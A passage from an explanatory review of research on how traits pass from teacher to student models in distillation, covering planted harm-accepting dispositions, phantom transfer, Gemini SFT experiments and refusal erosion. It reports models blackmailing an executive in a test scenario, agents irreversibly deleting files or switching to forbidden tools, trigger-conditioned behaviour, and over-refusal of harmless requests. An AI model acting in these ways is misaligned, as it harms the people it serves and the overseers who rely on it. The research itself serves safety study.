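The teachers answered questions from a pool of 16,364 science, technology and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 that all four versions of the teacher (original, control, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding) had answered correctly at least once. For each question, they took the first correct answer from each teacher, so the transfer sets had identical prompts and contained no harmful requests or refusals.

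The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B from Mistral, and Granite-4.1-8B from IBM. Qwen2.5 has the same developer as the Qwen3 teachers, so Granite and Ministral are the cleaner tests of transfer between families. Tang and Yen also repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table shows each student's harm avoidance, in percent, before training and after training on each teacher's answers. The last column is the gap between students of the two opposed teachers, in percentage points.

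| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
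| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

The Qwen3 teachers' answers to science questions moved all three students apart in the expected direction. This is surprising because two teachers with different priorities should write nearly the same correct answer, leaving a student little to learn about those priorities. The gap was always smaller than the 31.4 points between the teachers, as the agencies' experience with weakened relationships would suggest.

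The gaps in the table are somewhat high, because the runs shown there had the largest gap of three random seeds for both students. Retraining with the other two seeds gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. But the students differed in the same direction every time, and the difference was always highly significant.

The changes from before training are harder to interpret. Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before. The original Qwen3 teacher raised every student's rate of harm avoidance, which might mean that it transferred a disposition nobody planted, or that the students learned to reason better. The Mistral results give a reason to doubt that the disposition transferred, because the original Mistral teacher avoided harm in 36.8 percent of scenarios, but its Qwen2.5 student fell from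 35.3 to 26.6 percent. Comparing students of opposed teachers avoids this difficulty, since both students had the same questions and training procedure.

Transfer from the Mistral teachers was weaker, and there was essentially none for Granite. The Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, almost as much as the Qwen3 teachers, so a smaller difference between them doesn't explain the result. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

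The students also partly reproduced how the disposition varied with what was at risk. The two Qwen3 teachers differed by 31.4 points when people were at risk and by 10.8 points when only property was. Their Qwen2.5 students differed by 27.7 and 9.9 points, nearly the same proportion. The Granite students differed by 23.5 and 11.0 points, about three quarters of the teachers' difference for people and all of it for property. The Granite students' caution therefore depended slightly less on whether people or only property was at risk.

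### Refusals did not follow the same order

The students' compliance with harmful requests, as measured by HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, did not consistently follow their teachers' dispositions. Granite's harm-accepting student complied with more HarmBench requests than its harm-avoiding one (7.0 against 5.5 percent), but with fewer SORRY-Bench requests (22.0 against 23.0 percent). The Ministral students of the Qwen3 teachers differed in the expected direction on both benchmarks, but the Qwen2.5 students did not.

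The transfer was selective because the teachers' own refusal rates barely differed, which left the students no contrast in refusals to learn. On HarmBench, the Qwen3 pair complied with 5.5 and 5.0 percent of requests. The students learned a particular way of resolving conflicts, not a general tendency toward harmful behavior. A refusal benchmark can therefore miss a large change in how a model weighs people against goals. The experiment doesn't show whether a difference in refusals would also have transferred across model families.

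A third benchmark, PropensityBench, tests whether an agent switches to a forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing. When the forbidden tool's name made the harm explicit, Granite's harm-accepting student used it in 74.7 percent of the scenarios where it called any tool, compared with 68.1 percent for the harm-avoiding student. Qwen2.5's harm-accepting student also had the higher rate. But the benchmark scores unfinished scenarios as safe, and most of the difference for Granite disappears if they count as failures.

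### What carries the disposition

Divergence tokens, which Schrodi and colleagues had identified in number sequences, were an obvious possible explanation. Tang and Yen looked for them in the science answers by comparing the two teachers' most probable next tokens at every position.

Only about 2 percent of positions were divergent. The most frequent divergence tokens were function words, punctuation and formatting marks, and none of the forty most frequent for either teacher was related to harm or safety. Some words diverged for only one teacher, such as "How", which was a divergence token in 35 percent of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

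Tang and Yen then trained new students without counting these positions in the loss. Granite's gap fell 59 percent, from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and Qwen2.5's fell 29 percent, from 27.7 to 19.6. Excluding the same number of random positions instead left gaps of 26.1 and 27.1 points. Accuracy on new science questions did not change significantly.

The Granite result is convincing, since 9.5 is well below the gap with any of the three seeds. The Qwen2.5 result is less certain because changing the seed alone produced gaps as low as 18.7.

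Part of the gap may remain because the method considers only each teacher's most likely token. Suppose "therefore" is the most likely token at some position for both teachers, with a probability of 90 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. The position doesn't count as divergent, but over thousands of answers the two teachers will still use "therefore" at different rates.

Paraphrasing the answers was no more reliable as a remedy. Each of the three untrained student models paraphrased all the Qwen3 teachers' answers, and Tang and Yen trained each kind of student on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more often. The gap varied widely, and for Granite students it was about 22 points when Qwen2.5 had paraphrased the answers but only 7 when Granite had.

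The paraphrases stayed close to the originals. After Qwen2.5 rewrote the text, more than 90 percent of the words at divergent positions still appeared, and about 65 percent were divergence tokens again, compared with 6 to 12 percent of randomly chosen words. A freer rewrite might remove more of the signal.

The paraphrasing model may also add its own disposition to the text. When Ministral did the paraphrasing, even the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-avoiding teacher ended up with a harm-avoidance rate 10 points lower than before training. Ministral had the lowest harm avoidance of the three untrained models.

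Diluting the data worked better. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's answers to the same questions, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance rose from 31.0 to 47.4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result of training on the original teacher's answers alone. For Granite, they had to replace three quarters of the harm-accepting teacher's answers.

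In another experiment, the student answered the questions itself, and a Qwen3 teacher supplied only the probabilities it assigned to the student's text. Averaged over three seeds, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 28.4 percent of scenarios after training on the harm-accepting teacher's probabilities and in 35.8 percent after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. For Granite, the rates were 33.4 and 42.5 percent. These gaps are less than half the average gaps from training on the teachers' answers, but they show that a student can acquire a disposition from a teacher's probabilities alone.

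### Safety training after distillation

A developer could try to correct the student after distillation. Tang and Yen tried this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. They trained students of both the harm-accepting teacher and the original teacher on 5,000 pairs from a public safety dataset.

DPO raised harm avoidance in Granite's harm-accepting student from 28.1 to 65.5 percent, well above the 44.7 percent that the original teacher's student scored before DPO. But DPO also raised that student's score, to 72.5 percent, so a difference of 7 points remained. For Qwen2.5, DPO reduced the difference only from 14.6 to 12.8 points. Preference training can therefore more than offset a bad teacher's effect on the harm-avoidance score, at least for Granite, without erasing the teacher's influence. DPO also made Granite less willing to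 sacrifice property for its goal.

Contrary to the intended effect, ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses from the same dataset lowered harm avoidance to between 3 and 8 percent in all four students and increased their compliance with harmful requests.

### Agents that delete things

Developers also train agents (models that act through software tools) on trajectories, which are records of another agent's work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to delete files and accounts. They had it write plans for harmless tasks and discarded every plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool. They gave students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which an agent could delete or archive.

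A student with the same base model as its teacher chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, up from 1.2 percent before training. For a Qwen2.5-7B student, the rate rose from 16.2 percent to 25.5 percent.

The cross-family result is weak. The three Qwen students had rates of 35.4, 3.6 and 37.4 percent, so one of them deleted less than before. The teacher's plans were also very short and committed to one action immediately, and this format alone could make a student act rashly. Dang and colleagues tested this on Llama students, using teachers that had learned a similarly terse style but no habit of deleting. Those students chose a destructive action first in 6.9 and 16.4 percent of trials, an increase of 6 to 15 points from format alone. Nobody ran these controls on Qwen students, so format could explain their whole 9-point increase.

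The evidence is stronger for students that shared the teacher's base model. When agents could investigate before acting, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 11.2 percent for the control with the most closely matched format.

The filter may also have helped transmit the trait. In the three main runs, it removed 39 to 84 percent of the biased teacher's plans, and for many prompts it removed all of them. The set of surviving prompts could therefore contain information about the teacher, even if every remaining plan is harmless. The imprinting experiment avoided this problem by using the same questions for every teacher.

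### Phantom transfer and the objection about leaked meaning

Stronger cross-family results exist for a simpler disposition, fondness for a person, country or religion. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a Gemma-3 or GPT-4.1 teacher to feel positively about a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, while giving brief answers to 52,000 everyday prompts. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. A language model that had been told about the scheme then rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any in which it detected even slight positive sentiment.

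Students from other model families still acquired the fondness. After training on Gemma-3's answers, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64 percent of replies about its favorite religion and Reagan in 80 percent of replies to the equivalent question. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction almost never named either. When another model paraphrased every answer before training, the rates were still 44 and 60 percent.

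The filters may have missed related content. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), an earlier post on the same method, gives examples that passed both filters. The teacher that loved Catholicism answered "a thorny crown" when asked for a metaphor about how homework can make a student feel. In the later study, the data from a teacher that loved the United Kingdom included "bin liners" in a list of things people forget for a party. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report that follow-up work found subtle traces of this kind, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. Their own results are consistent with such traces explaining the transfer between families.

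This objection is probably right about how the trait passes to the student, but filtering isn't an easy solution. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labeled examples to tell which of four targets an answer came from, or whether it was clean. It was right about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Each answer therefore contains very little information about the target, but a student learns from tens of thousands of them. Removing every answer the classifier flagged stopped the transfer for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

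As the objection would predict, the student named Catholicism more often when the prompts were more open-ended. It did so more than half the time with 5,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20 percent of the time with 5,000 moderately open-ended ones. A teacher has more room to express an association in a story than in a short factual answer.

Draganov and colleagues also produced data by adding a steering vector for the target to the teacher's activations, and left that data unfiltered. The text openly praised the target, so it should have worked best if only visible meaning mattered. Yet students usually mentioned the target or something similar less than 20 percent of the time. The researchers found this confusing and could not identify which features of the text caused the transfer.

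Phantom transfer can also carry a disposition that depends on context. In one experiment, the teacher rewrote prompts while instructed to like Reagan and answered them while instructed to like Catholicism. Students trained on half this data and half clean data mentioned Catholicism more often when a question referred to Reagan than when it referred to robotics or jazz.

Dang and colleagues got the opposite result with an agent that deleted things only after a trigger phrase. Its students acquired none of the conditional behavior. Dang and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have learned the behavior too weakly. Another possible reason for the difference is that the Reagan data contained faint traces of both the condition and the response, which students trained on it could connect.

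### Whether transfer needs a shared base model

Transfer in general does not need a shared base model, and the imprinting and phantom-transfer results would be very hard to explain if it did. The original claim that a shared base model is necessary is still nearly right for number sequences. Feng and colleagues, like Schrodi's group before them, found transfer through numbers between different base models, but it was weak.

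The difference probably comes from what the models share. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they all associate "bin liners" with Britain. A link between owls and the number 285 depends on one model's weights, so there is no reason to expect it in another model. Draganov and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their results.

Blank and colleagues tested part of this idea. They extracted steering vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5 and from OLMo-3, which belongs to a different model family. They then checked whether adding a trait's vector to a model made it better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait. It reliably did when the teacher was the same model. But adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as expected if the links between traits and numbers are specific to each model. The vectors also did not change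 how well OLMo predicted Qwen's prose about the traits, although shared associations should have helped there. Shared meaning is the best available explanation, but the evidence for it is therefore incomplete.

Ordinary prose also leaves the teacher less freedom than number sequences do. A physics problem determines most of the words in a correct solution, while almost any number can come next in a random list. This may be why only 2 percent of positions were divergent in Tang and Yen's answers, a much smaller share than Schrodi and colleagues found in number sequences. Excluding divergent positions removed most of the transfer in Schrodi's experiments, but it left much of the gap in prose. Prose seems to have fewer positions that can carry a signal, but a larger share of that signal seems to affect other models.

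It is less clear how readable the signal in the imprinting data is. A science answer has no obvious counterpart to "bin liners," and the divergence tokens look innocuous. But a teacher that has learned to discount risks might also hedge less or state conclusions more firmly, and any student could learn from that style. The effect survives paraphrasing by unrelated models, which suggests that at least part of it comes from word choice or style of this kind rather than from quirks of the Qwen3 weights.

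Results depend on the training method, which complicates comparisons between experiments. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students on 25,800 number sequences generated by a teacher trained to prefer cats, which had the same base model. A student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named cats as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transmitted the preference strongly. Nief and colleagues had reported that transmission peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks, but Feng and colleagues found that this peak disappeared when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

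A failed transfer between families may therefore partly reflect too little data or the wrong settings. The positive results also depend on settings. Tang and Yen trained their students with LoRA, as did Dang and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues found that phantom transfer was stronger with LoRA than when all the weights were trained. A company that trains all the weights might see less transfer from the same answers, though it would probably also use far more answers than Tang and Yen's 6,943.

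## Experiments that swap or delete parts of the training data

In the planted-trait experiments, researchers chose a disposition and trained it into the teacher. Commercial models also have dispositions that nobody planted, and in 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find out where some of Gemini's came from.

After pretraining, Gemini goes through SFT and then further stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) first compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The comparison covered decisions in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, cheating on a programming task, and responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and production models behaved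 very similarly.

The researchers don't extend this finding to other model families, and they note that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also expect that many of the behaviors their automated raters flagged in the user prompts are false positives. The comparison shows that the later stages added little, but it can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining. One reader of the post suggested a less general explanation, that Gemini's later safety training is weak.

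Experiments on open models give the finding some support. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two public datasets and asked them about contested subjects such as immigration. WildChat, which contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, is mostly neutral on such subjects. Alpaca, which is also model-written, mostly takes a supportive stance. The fine-tuned models moved toward the stance of their dataset, often early in training. A small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points after training on WildChat and by 1 point after training on Alpaca.

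Later preference training on standard datasets usually changed these stances less than SFT did, although some shifts on climate change reached 20 points or more. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets rarely differ in values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that did differ, DPO changed the models' stances much more. SFT therefore seems to have the larger effect partly because the standard preference data contains so little contrast in values.

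### One set of prompts, four teachers

If SFT is where Gemini acquires its unwanted traits, a developer might hope to remove them by deleting the examples that show them. This often works badly. In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the reason by studying three traits:

- Blackmail. In a contrived scenario adapted from Anthropic, the model handles a company's email and finds compromising information about an executive. The measure is how often it uses the information as a threat.
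- Doubt about the date. The model summarizes documents dated 2026, and the measure is how often it expresses doubt that the year really is 2026. The test has 800 prompts.
- Negative emotion. A user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and an automated rater scores the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

The researchers needed a second source of training data, generated by models that lacked these traits. They drew 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and made four transfer sets with those prompts. One set kept the original responses, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Each of the other three used responses from a single model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The student was always a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash.

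Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses committed blackmail and doubted the date, while students trained on the original Olmo responses mostly did not. The prompts and the student's starting weights were the same, so the responses must have made the difference. The Kimi and GLM students' scores also tended to track those of their own teachers.

However, the students doubted the date less often than their teachers and committed blackmail more often. Only the lower rate of doubt fits the weakening that statistical agencies found in their synthetic files.

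Differences in capability could confound the blackmail results, because a model that never notices the opportunity can't take it. That is probably why Olmo itself doesn't blackmail anyone. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students. When it did notice, it was the least likely of the students to blackmail, so its disposition was also different.

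Negative emotion behaved differently from the other traits. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, but changing the teacher that answered those prompts made no significant difference. The student's pretraining seemed to matter too, since the Gemini student expressed more negative emotion than an Olmo model trained on Olmo's data. Gemini's SFT prompts may include frustrating situations that Olmo's lack, or may not specify the right reaction to such situations. The researchers did not test these possibilities.

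### Swapping responses and deleting prompts

To find out which of Gemini's responses carried the traits, the researchers first mixed the two sources at random, taking each response from either Gemini or the Olmo data. Doubt about the date rose almost linearly with Gemini's share. Blackmail was noisier and rose faster at first, so a fairly small share of Gemini's responses was enough to produce much of it.

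They then selected particular groups of prompts, mostly by guessing what might matter. An automated rater picked out 540 prompts where Gemini's response or Olmo's involved role-play, and 734 where either mentioned a date. For most groups, they trained four students:

1. Gemini's responses for the group and Olmo's for everything else.
2. No examples from the group and Olmo's responses for everything else.
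3. Olmo's responses for the group and Gemini's for everything else.
4. No examples from the group and Gemini's responses for everything else.

Blackmail appeared when Gemini had written only the 540 role-play responses, and disappeared when Gemini had written every response except those. Doubt about the date depended on the date responses in the same way. Each group made up only 5 to 7 percent of the data, but Gemini's responses in that group were enough to produce the trait, and replacing them was enough to remove it.

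Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A student trained on Gemini's responses to everything else, with no role-play examples, still committed blackmail. A developer who tested the role-play examples only by deleting them would have concluded that they were irrelevant.

No other group affected doubt about the date more than its size would suggest. Blackmail was much less tied to any one group, and almost every group of Gemini responses increased it. One group consisted of 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that Gemini or Olmo had refused. Using Gemini's responses to those prompts raised the blackmail rate, even though they made up less than 1 percent of the training data.

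The researchers think Gemini commits blackmail in this test because it tends to role-play, and that a student model acquires the blackmail along with the role-playing. If so, the test partly measures how readily a model plays along with a dramatic scenario. That would make the result weaker evidence that Gemini would commit blackmail in a real company, but it would also make the trait harder to filter out, because a search for threats or coercion would miss most of the role-play that apparently transmits it.

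### Possible reasons why filtering fails

The researchers had started with seven possible explanations. The experiments weakened several of them, at least for blackmail and doubt about the date.

Pretraining alone can't explain either trait, because the student would then have shown both after any SFT, including SFT on Olmo's responses. The choice of prompts can't explain them either, because students trained on identical prompts behaved differently. This rules out explanations in which some prompts cause strange generalization or the prompt set contains too little information about the test situation.

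Subliminal learning is also unlikely to be the main cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The traits also don't seem to come from a student identifying as Gemini and then adopting everything it learned about Gemini in pretraining. If they did, all three traits should have moved together, but negative emotion didn't follow the other two.

The experiments don't clearly favor either of the two remaining explanations. One is that the filter misses mild examples of the trait. A response that expresses slight surprise at a date could teach a student to doubt dates, even though no rater would flag it. The other is that the student infers a whole character from the data. Gemini's remaining responses would then suggest an assistant that also doubts the date, and the student would adopt that behavior without seeing examples of it. The researchers say the smooth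 increase in the random mixtures mildly favors the second explanation, but many mild examples would produce a smooth increase too.

### A replication with open models

A later replication used open-weight models and drew each student from a different model family than its teacher, which makes subliminal learning unlikely. For negative emotion, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is known for sounding distressed under criticism, and the student was a pretrained nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The teacher answered 20,000 prompts from the same kind of Olmo data. An automated rater scored its responses for negative emotion from 0 to 10, and the filter removed every response that scored 1 or more.

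The student still expressed more negative emotion than a control student trained on a Llama model's responses, though its average score was only 0.68 out of 10, mostly from mild expressions. Combining the judgments of several raters raised the number of deleted responses from 1,011 to 1,988, but the average only fell to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs.

The replication also tested whether the student's responses were emotional only because it had learned to identify as Gemma. Removing every response that mentioned Google or Gemma from the training data stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but its responses were just as emotional.

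The teacher therefore affected negative emotion in this replication but not in the Gemini experiment. The students may explain the difference, because a pretrained Gemini seems to express negative emotion more readily than other models, which could hide a modest effect from the teacher. Gemma 3 may also be a more extreme teacher than any that answered Olmo's prompts in the original study.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which committed it almost every time. The results depended heavily on the student:

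| Student | Blackmail before training | Blackmail after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (120B, from Nvidia) | 4.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | – | 0–1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | at most about 3% |

The Llama student was probably too small for a fair test, since about half of its attempts at the scenario turned into gibberish. The Qwen student engaged with the scenario, but in one example it dismissed the emails about the affair as a personal matter. Nemotron was the only student that had already been trained for chat, which may have helped, although its tool use was as inconsistent as Qwen's.

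Transfer was similarly uneven in Tang and Yen's experiments. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that more data strengthens transfer across model families, though how much depends on the trait. But the amount of data can't explain why only Nemotron acquired the blackmail behavior, because all three students trained on roughly the same 20,000 responses.

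Swapping and deleting data had nearly the same effects in Nemotron as in Gemini. Deleting the role-play prompts, about 4 percent of the total, left the blackmail rate at 26.2 percent, compared with 25.8 percent when nothing was deleted. Replacing the responses with ones from a Qwen model that rarely commits blackmail cut the rate to 8.7 percent, removing about four fifths of the increase caused by training on Gemma's responses. For political censorship, adding new prompts on the censored subjects with honest answers reduced censorship more than deletion did.

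### What a student does with a gap

According to statistical theory, deleting data differs from swapping it because a model can fill the gap by extrapolating. If an agency deletes all the records in one cell of a table, a model fitted to the rest can still predict that cell's contents from neighboring cells. Similarly, a student model trained without one kind of prompt extrapolates from the kinds it was trained on.

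Suppose the student's behavior in the blackmail test is an average over its training examples, with more weight on similar ones:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ measures how strongly example $i$ points toward the trait, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its similarity to the test situation. Suppose the role-play examples have 90 percent of the total weight. In Gemini's responses, let $y$ be 0.40 for role-play examples and 0.35 for all other examples, because the same habits appear in those in other forms. In Olmo's responses, let $y$ be 0 for every example.

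| Role-play responses | Other responses | Predicted rate | Blackmail in the Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 39.5% | High |
| Deleted | Gemini | 35% | High |
| Olmo | Gemini | 3.5% | Low |
| Gemini | Olmo | 36% | High |
| Deleted | Olmo | 0% | Low |
| Olmo | Olmo | 0% | Low |

The numbers are invented, but they follow the observed pattern. After deletion removes the most relevant examples, the average depends on the next most relevant ones, which also came from Gemini. Swapping keeps the most relevant examples in place but changes what the model learns from them.

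The model predicts that a trait rises linearly with Gemini's share of a random mixture, which is nearly true of doubt about the date but not of blackmail. It also doesn't easily account for the visible effect of 89 responses from a safety dataset.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Epifano trained a student model on 6,849 model-written pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat examples. Training on such advice can make a model broadly misaligned, and this student gave misaligned answers to 28.5 percent of a set of unrelated questions. Epifano chose some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had another model correct them, keeping the number of training steps constant.

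Deletion leaves the student with fewer medical answers, but all of them are still bad. Correcting a quarter of the medical answers reduces the bad share to 75 percent. The last column of the table shows what the rate of misaligned answers would be if it were proportional to that share.

| Change to the bad answers | Medical answers still bad | Misaligned answers, observed | If proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
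| None | 100% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Delete 10% | 100% | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| Delete 25% | 100% | 26.8% | 28.5% |
| Delete 50% | 100% | 26.3% | 28.5% |
| Correct 10% | 90% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| Correct 25% | 75% | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| Correct 50% | 50% | 14.1% | 14.3% |

The fit is surprisingly close for such a crude rule. It suggests that the student mainly learns how medical questions get answered, and that the number of examples matters much less. Correcting a quarter of the bad answers also did more than deleting half of them. This answers the objection to the Gemini result that a swap is a bigger change than a deletion because it both removes an example and adds one.

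Epifano found further signs that the content of the replacement matters. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them did not lower the rate. After a deletion, adding correct answers to new medical questions recovered part of the benefit. Even answers about bicycles and home improvement helped when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had written them, while human answers to the same questions made almost no difference. All these results come from three to six training runs per condition and a very small LoRA adapter, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

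Deleting examples should remove a trait when the neighboring examples don't share it. The teacher discussed earlier refuses 90 percent of prompts that combine a sensitive topic with a sign of bad intent, and 2 percent of all others. If a developer deletes every prompt with both features, the nearest remaining examples have a refusal rate of 2 percent, so the student will probably comply with such prompts. A refusal confined to a rare context is therefore easy to delete, deliberately or by accident, while a general habit such as role-playing survives.

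The limited evidence supports this. Epifano summarizes a study that tried to filter seven behaviors out of Olmo 3's SFT data. For every behavior except refusal, deleting the examples that seemed most responsible generally worked no better than deleting random ones. The other six were mostly general chatbot habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue, and several appeared even in models trained only on programming problems.

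One result in that study fits poorly with the account given here. Removing bold type from the training responses, a form of replacement, did not make the model use less of it. A reader's quick attempt at replication suggested that removing bold type from the right examples does reduce its use, so the exception may not hold.

A model's behavior before training also matters. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an Olmo 2 model that began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training. Deleting the preference pairs most responsible removed much of this compliance, and reversing their labels removed somewhat more. Deletion probably worked because the model already refused these requests before preference training, and it kept refusing once the pairs that taught it to comply were gone. A student that has only been pretrained would start without those refusals.

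Replacing training responses with refusals can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, deleted or replaced 2.5 percent of the SFT data for an Olmo 2 model. The model's score on HarmBench, where higher means safer, was originally 0.84 and stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 after deletions. When they replaced the responses they had identified as influential with compliant ones, it fell to between 0.42 and 0.58. Replacing influential responses with refusals raised it slightly, to 0.86 at best, but that model's score for answering harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

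A developer who wants to replace responses also has to know which prompts matter. The connection between blackmail and role-play isn't obvious, and the Gemini researchers found it by guessing. Epifano's last experiment suggests that the exact prompts may not always be necessary. Brief further training on corrected versions of the bad answers reduced the misaligned model's rate from 28.5 to 2.4 percent, and training on correct answers to different medical questions reduced it to 2.5 percent. But there the developer already knew that the problem came from medical advice.

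## Refusal rates before and after ordinary distillation

Unlike the traits traced in the Gemini experiments, refusing harmful requests is a trait developers want to keep. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how ordinary distillation affects it, using teachers in which no trait had been deliberately planted. The researchers counted how many harmful requests a student answered before and after being distilled for some task, and most students answered more of them afterwards.

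This can happen for three reasons. The transfer set may contain no refusals, so the student cannot learn the teacher's. Training may erode refusals that the student already had. The teacher may also refuse poorly, in which case a student that copies it faithfully will too. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs the refusal rates of the teacher and of the student before training, and preferably a control student trained on the same prompts with answers from another source. Few studies report all of these.

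### Erosion by harmless training data

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small chat models from three families, each from a larger model in the same family. They used a public dataset of about 15,000 everyday instructions. The students learned partly from the dataset's reference answers and partly from the teacher's token probabilities, so this was not distillation through text alone.

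The researchers also varied the prompt template, the formatting around a prompt. A chat template adds markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, while the plain version has the same words without the markers. They tested every model in its chat format, the format most users would encounter. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered on two benchmarks.

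| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Reference answers only, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
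| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

Distillation in the chat format weakened refusals in all six rows, but much of this damage also occurred without a teacher. In three rows, training on the reference answers alone weakened refusals slightly more than distillation did. The main cause therefore seems to be further training on data in which every request gets an answer. The clearest exception is Llama on HarmBench, where distillation added 17 points.

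The plain format did much less damage, but it also taught the students less. Gemma's score for following instructions rose from 22 to 30 with chat-format distillation and only to 24 with the plain format. Test prompts with chat markers also hid some of the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers, the plain-format Gemma student answered 41 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 20 percent before training. A student can therefore lose refusals mainly in the format it was trained on.

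Measurements of the models' activations are consistent with this. Refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. After plain-format distillation, that direction had hardly changed when measured on chat prompts, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99. After chat-format distillation, the similarity was between 0.53 and 0.75.

Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the match between the student's and teacher's templates matters more than either template alone, although they conclude that the student's matters more than the teacher's. The Gemma student answered 18 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests when only the student used the chat format, 17 percent when only the teacher did, and 51 percent when both did. Students with mismatched formats may have learned less from their teachers. Mixing formats also gave uneven results. A Llama student with half its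 examples in chat format scored 23 percent on HarmBench, where lower is better, compared with 30 percent for one with none.

The researchers acknowledge three limits. They used only everyday instructions, so code, mathematics and reasoning data might have different effects. They trained with LoRA instead of updating all the weights. They scored the answers with automated judges, which may miss some kinds of harmful content, although each benchmark kept the same judge throughout.

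At statistical agencies, the closest parallel to the erosion of refusals is the treatment of small, dispersed groups in the NIST benchmark, where some methods seem to have filled in sparse records with patterns from other people. Harmful requests are similarly sparse in everyday instructions, and the student treats them as it learned to treat harmless ones. The parallel is inexact because an agency's model has no earlier behavior to lose.

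### Refusals missing from the transfer set

A student can lose a refusal that its teacher would have made. Rath (2026) studied this in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, using questions about stereotypes. A question might mention an old man and a young man, give no further information, and ask which of them is bad with computers. The right response is to decline to choose. This differs from refusing a harmful request, but it can be counted the same way.

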